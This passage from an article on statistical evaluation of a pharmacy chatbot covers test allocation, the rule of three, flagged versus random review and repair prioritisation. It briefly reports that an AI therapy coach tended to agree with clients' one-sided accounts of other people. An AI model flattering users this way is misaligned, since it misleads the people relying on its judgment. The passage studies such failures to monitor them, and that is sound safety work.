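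Liu and colleagues use a simpler fix, adding a constant of 0.75 to every standard deviation. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail test is never above 0.5, so the constant always outweighs it, and no stratum drops to zero because its pilot happened to find no failures. In the pharmacy example, the constant would raise the allocation for typing errors from 74 cases to 164. Off-topic requests would still get only one case, because their low severity weight keeps their share small.

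### A minimum for every failure

One test of off-topic requests is too few. The course notes require at least two samples per stratum, because a single result gives no information about variation. Two tests would meet that minimum but would still be too few to check whether the failure belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

The low rank of off-topic requests depends on a guess that they are harmless. Most may be about football or parking, but someone might also tell a pharmacy chatbot that they no longer want to live. If the chatbot replies that it can only discuss medicines, the severity weight of 0.1 is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The team would probably discover this only by testing a variety of off-topic messages.

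Suppose the team sets a minimum of 100 cases per failure. It gives 100 each to typing errors and off-topic requests, then divides the remaining 1,800 by Neyman allocation. Drug facts get 185, emergencies 773 and interactions 842. The margin of error for total harm rises only from about ±1,060 to ±1,090. With 100 varied cases of a failure, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any problem that affects at least 3% of such cases.

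This small loss of precision is typical. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper in Statistics Canada's survey journal, proves that precision changes little near the best compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation. A developer can therefore round the numbers generously and doesn't need to recalculate the split whenever an input changes slightly.

### Tests that look for unknown failures

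Neyman allocation is for estimating harm from failures the team has already listed. To discover new failures, the team needs variety more than precision. Using the 826 emergency cases to test 826 different situations is more likely to reveal an emergency that the chatbot always misses than testing about 41 situations 20 times each.

Some situations are much more dangerous than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of clinical questions called RadSaFE-200. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models made a high-risk error. A separate label for "unsafe" answers was zero on all 15, so a team that looked only at that label would have missed these questions, as would a team that tested one model on hundreds of variants of an easy question.

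Running each case only once can miss rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many harmful requests that seem safe after one answer produce a harmful answer if the tester repeats them. The paper estimates how often this happens with importance sampling, in which the tester collects harmful answers from a deliberately less safe model, then corrects for how much less likely the real model is to give them. For example, if the less safe model gives a dangerous answer 20% of the time, and the real model is one thousandth as likely to write each of those answers, the real model's rate is about 0.02%.

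This saves many runs, but it requires the probabilities that the real model assigns to whole answers, and a less safe model that fails in the same ways. The paper is about models that comply with harmful requests, so the method may not work as well for missed emergencies. A pharmacy team could start by running many different cases once each, then repeat those with vague or barely acceptable answers.

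### The rule of three

A developer may also need evidence that a failure is rarer than some limit, for instance before releasing an update. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from asking which failure rate p would produce n passes in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

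Three hundred tests without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age groups, and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, so a developer who enters 1% into the ranking as an estimate after 300 clean tests will overstate the harm if the true rate is 0.01%.

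*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before concluding anything from zero events. If graders notice only two thirds of the chatbot's failures, 3,000 tests with no failures found support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.15%, rather than the 0.1% that would apply if graders caught every failure.

Proving a strict limit takes many tests. The 3,000 clean tests exceed the pharmacy team's entire budget, and even a good model may fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000. Starting is also pointless while the chatbot misses 20% of emergencies, because about 165 of the 826 cases would be failures. The team should fix those failures first, then use new cases for the proof.

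The tests also have to be independent. Versions of the same case tend to pass or fail together, as they did in the ChatGPT Health test and in NOHARM. If the pharmacy team made its 826 cases from ten emergencies, and results for versions of the same emergency had a correlation of 0.5, the set would provide about as much information as 20 independent cases.

### Random review and flagged review

After release, the team has to choose which conversations its physicians read. The chatbot misses 100 emergencies a month, or one in 1,000 conversations. If physicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, they will find one missed emergency on average, with a 37% chance of finding none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

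Now suppose software flags conversations that seem to contain an emergency sign. It flags 450 of the 500 emergencies (90% recall), and a quarter of the conversations it flags are emergencies (25% precision), so it flags 1,800 conversations in total. If physicians read 1,000 of these, they will see about 250 emergencies, of which the chatbot will have missed about 50, so the same amount of reading finds 50 times as many failures.

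In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report a real example from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They sampled 20,000 conversations and used a language model to check each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the 344 flagged conversations that the app's own risk detector had missed.

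| | Flagged conversations that the detector missed | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Read by clinicians | 344 | 600 |
| Confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 80 | 6 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

By the rule of three, the random sample puts the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 people showed signs of risk, and no failures in six conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 40% among people at risk. The denominator also matters for the three failures, which are 0.015% of all the conversations sampled but 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the detector missed.

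Physicians at the pharmacy company still need to read some unflagged conversations, because the flag misses 50 emergencies. The chatbot would mishandle ten of these if it did as well on them as on the others. But if indirect wording confused both the flag and the chatbot, the chatbot could mishandle 30 of the 50. Physicians would then find about 39 failures, rather than 50, in 1,000 flagged conversations, and the emergency detection would seem better than it was.

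If the team reads 800 flagged and 200 random conversations, it will find about 40 missed emergencies instead of 50. In return, it has a 95% chance of seeing any given failure that affects at least 1.5% of conversations, including failures nobody has listed. This seems worthwhile, although 200 conversations are far too few to measure how many emergencies the flag misses.

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe a mixture like this at Grow Therapy, a company whose AI coach has had more than 350,000 conversations with therapy clients. Clinicians review safety events first, read more of the conversations that were unusually long or that software rated poorly, and use a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. They found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, which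 the company then adjusted, and that the coach tended to agree with clients' one-sided accounts of other people. The paper doesn't compare this mixture with other ways of choosing conversations, so it doesn't show that the proportions are right.

A pharmacy team could also read conversations that almost triggered the flag. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four attempts, and found no failures. The team could learn more about its flag from these conversations than from a random sample of routine questions, though it would still miss emergencies that the software didn't detect at all.

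### Estimating totals from a mixed sample

A team that deliberately reads more of the dangerous conversations has to weight each conversation by how many it represents, because the share of failures in its sample isn't a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate. If physicians read 1,000 of the 1,800 flagged conversations, each represents 1.8, so 50 missed emergencies in the sample imply 90 among all 1,800.

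If they also read 1,000 of the 98,200 unflagged conversations, each one they read represents 98.2 unflagged conversations. This sample has about a 10% chance of containing a missed emergency. Finding one would raise the estimated total from 90 to 188, although the true number is 100. A team that sees such a jump should read more unflagged conversations before concluding that the chatbot has become worse.

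Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into strata and sample likely errors more often within each one. For software that misreads about 1% of handwritten digits, their method was nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favoring likely errors without using strata did slightly worse than random sampling because the software's scores were a poor guide to its mistakes. They allocate labels in proportion to each stratum's size because they consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring, since estimating the variation within each stratum would itself take many labels. For the pharmacy chatbot, however, proportional allocation would put almost all the reading into unflagged conversations, so a rough guess at the variation is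 probably better than ignoring it.

### How wrong the inputs can be

In the example, missed emergencies cause twice as much harm as missed interactions. That difference disappears if the trigger share, failure rate and chance of acting for emergencies are each 21% lower than the team estimates (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

The team can test the ranking by replacing each input with a range. Suppose that, for each failure, each of these three inputs independently has a 95% chance of falling between about half and twice its estimate, and the severity weights stay fixed. In a simulation with inputs spread evenly around their estimates on a logarithmic scale, interactions would outrank emergencies in about 21% of runs. Typing errors would outrank drug facts in fewer than 1% of runs and would almost never outrank emergencies.

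The uncertainty about the order of C and E hardly affects the plan, because both get hundreds of tests either way. It would matter if the team had the money to work on only one of them. In that case, sampling conversations to find out how often emergency signs occur might be a better use of money than testing the model again.

### Choosing what to repair

The largest harm isn't always the best one to repair first. Suppose the team has three possible repairs, again with invented numbers:

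| Repair | Harm prevented a month | Weeks of work | Harm prevented per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask about other medicines before recommending one | 1,250 | 5 | 250 |
| Correct spelling before the model reads the message | 330 | 2 | 165 |
| Retrain the model to recognise emergencies | 2,500 | 25 | 100 |

A team that fixed the emergency failures first would prevent no harm for 25 weeks. If it started with the question about medicines, it would prevent 1,250 harms a month after five weeks and still have time for the retraining. The spelling correction needs its own tests, because software that changes an unfamiliar drug name to a familiar one would turn a typing error into false information about a drug.

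Repairs can also overlap. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that choosing from the top of a priority list does not reduce risk the most when the benefits of different actions are correlated. For example, showing a fixed emergency message might prevent 3,000 of the 5,000 from missed emergencies, and a separate emergency detector might also prevent 3,000. But if both catch mostly the same obvious cases, together they might prevent only 3,500. A team that could make only two repairs would prevent more by combining one of these with the question about medicines, for a total of 3,000 + 1,250 = 4,250.

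Harms can be correlated too. The chatbot's drug facts and interaction checks may depend on the same database, so one bad update could double both failures on the same day, adding 3,300 a month to the harm. If the team listed these as two separate and unlikely events, it would underestimate the chance of a very bad month and might not think to check the database before every update.

### Objections to adding harms together

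With these weights, 100 patients who get a slightly wrong answer about hand cream count as much as one who stays at home during a heart attack. Many people would reject that, and some would say that no number of trivial harms could outweigh a death. Giving severe harms a larger weight doesn't fully answer this second objection, because a trivial harm that is common enough would still rank above a rare catastrophic one.

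Ranking by severity first, and by frequency only within each severity level, would meet this objection. But a team that applied this ranking strictly to testing would use all 2,000 cases on emergencies as long as the chatbot still missed any, and patients would go on taking dangerous combinations of medicines. A team can avoid this by setting a limit on severe failures, reserving enough tests to check that the chatbot stays within it, and allocating the rest according to expected harm.

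A moderate average severity can also hide severe harms within a row. E's weight of 10 could mean that every missed interaction is moderately harmful, or that one in 11 is as bad as a missed emergency (weight 100) and the other ten are trivial (weight 1), since (100 + 10 × 1) / 11 = 10. In the second case, about 23 of the 250 patients who act on a missed interaction each month would suffer severe harm, compared with 50 who act on a missed emergency. The team should split E into dangerous combinations, such as warfarin with ibuprofen, and minor ones, and test the dangerous ones alongside the emergencies.
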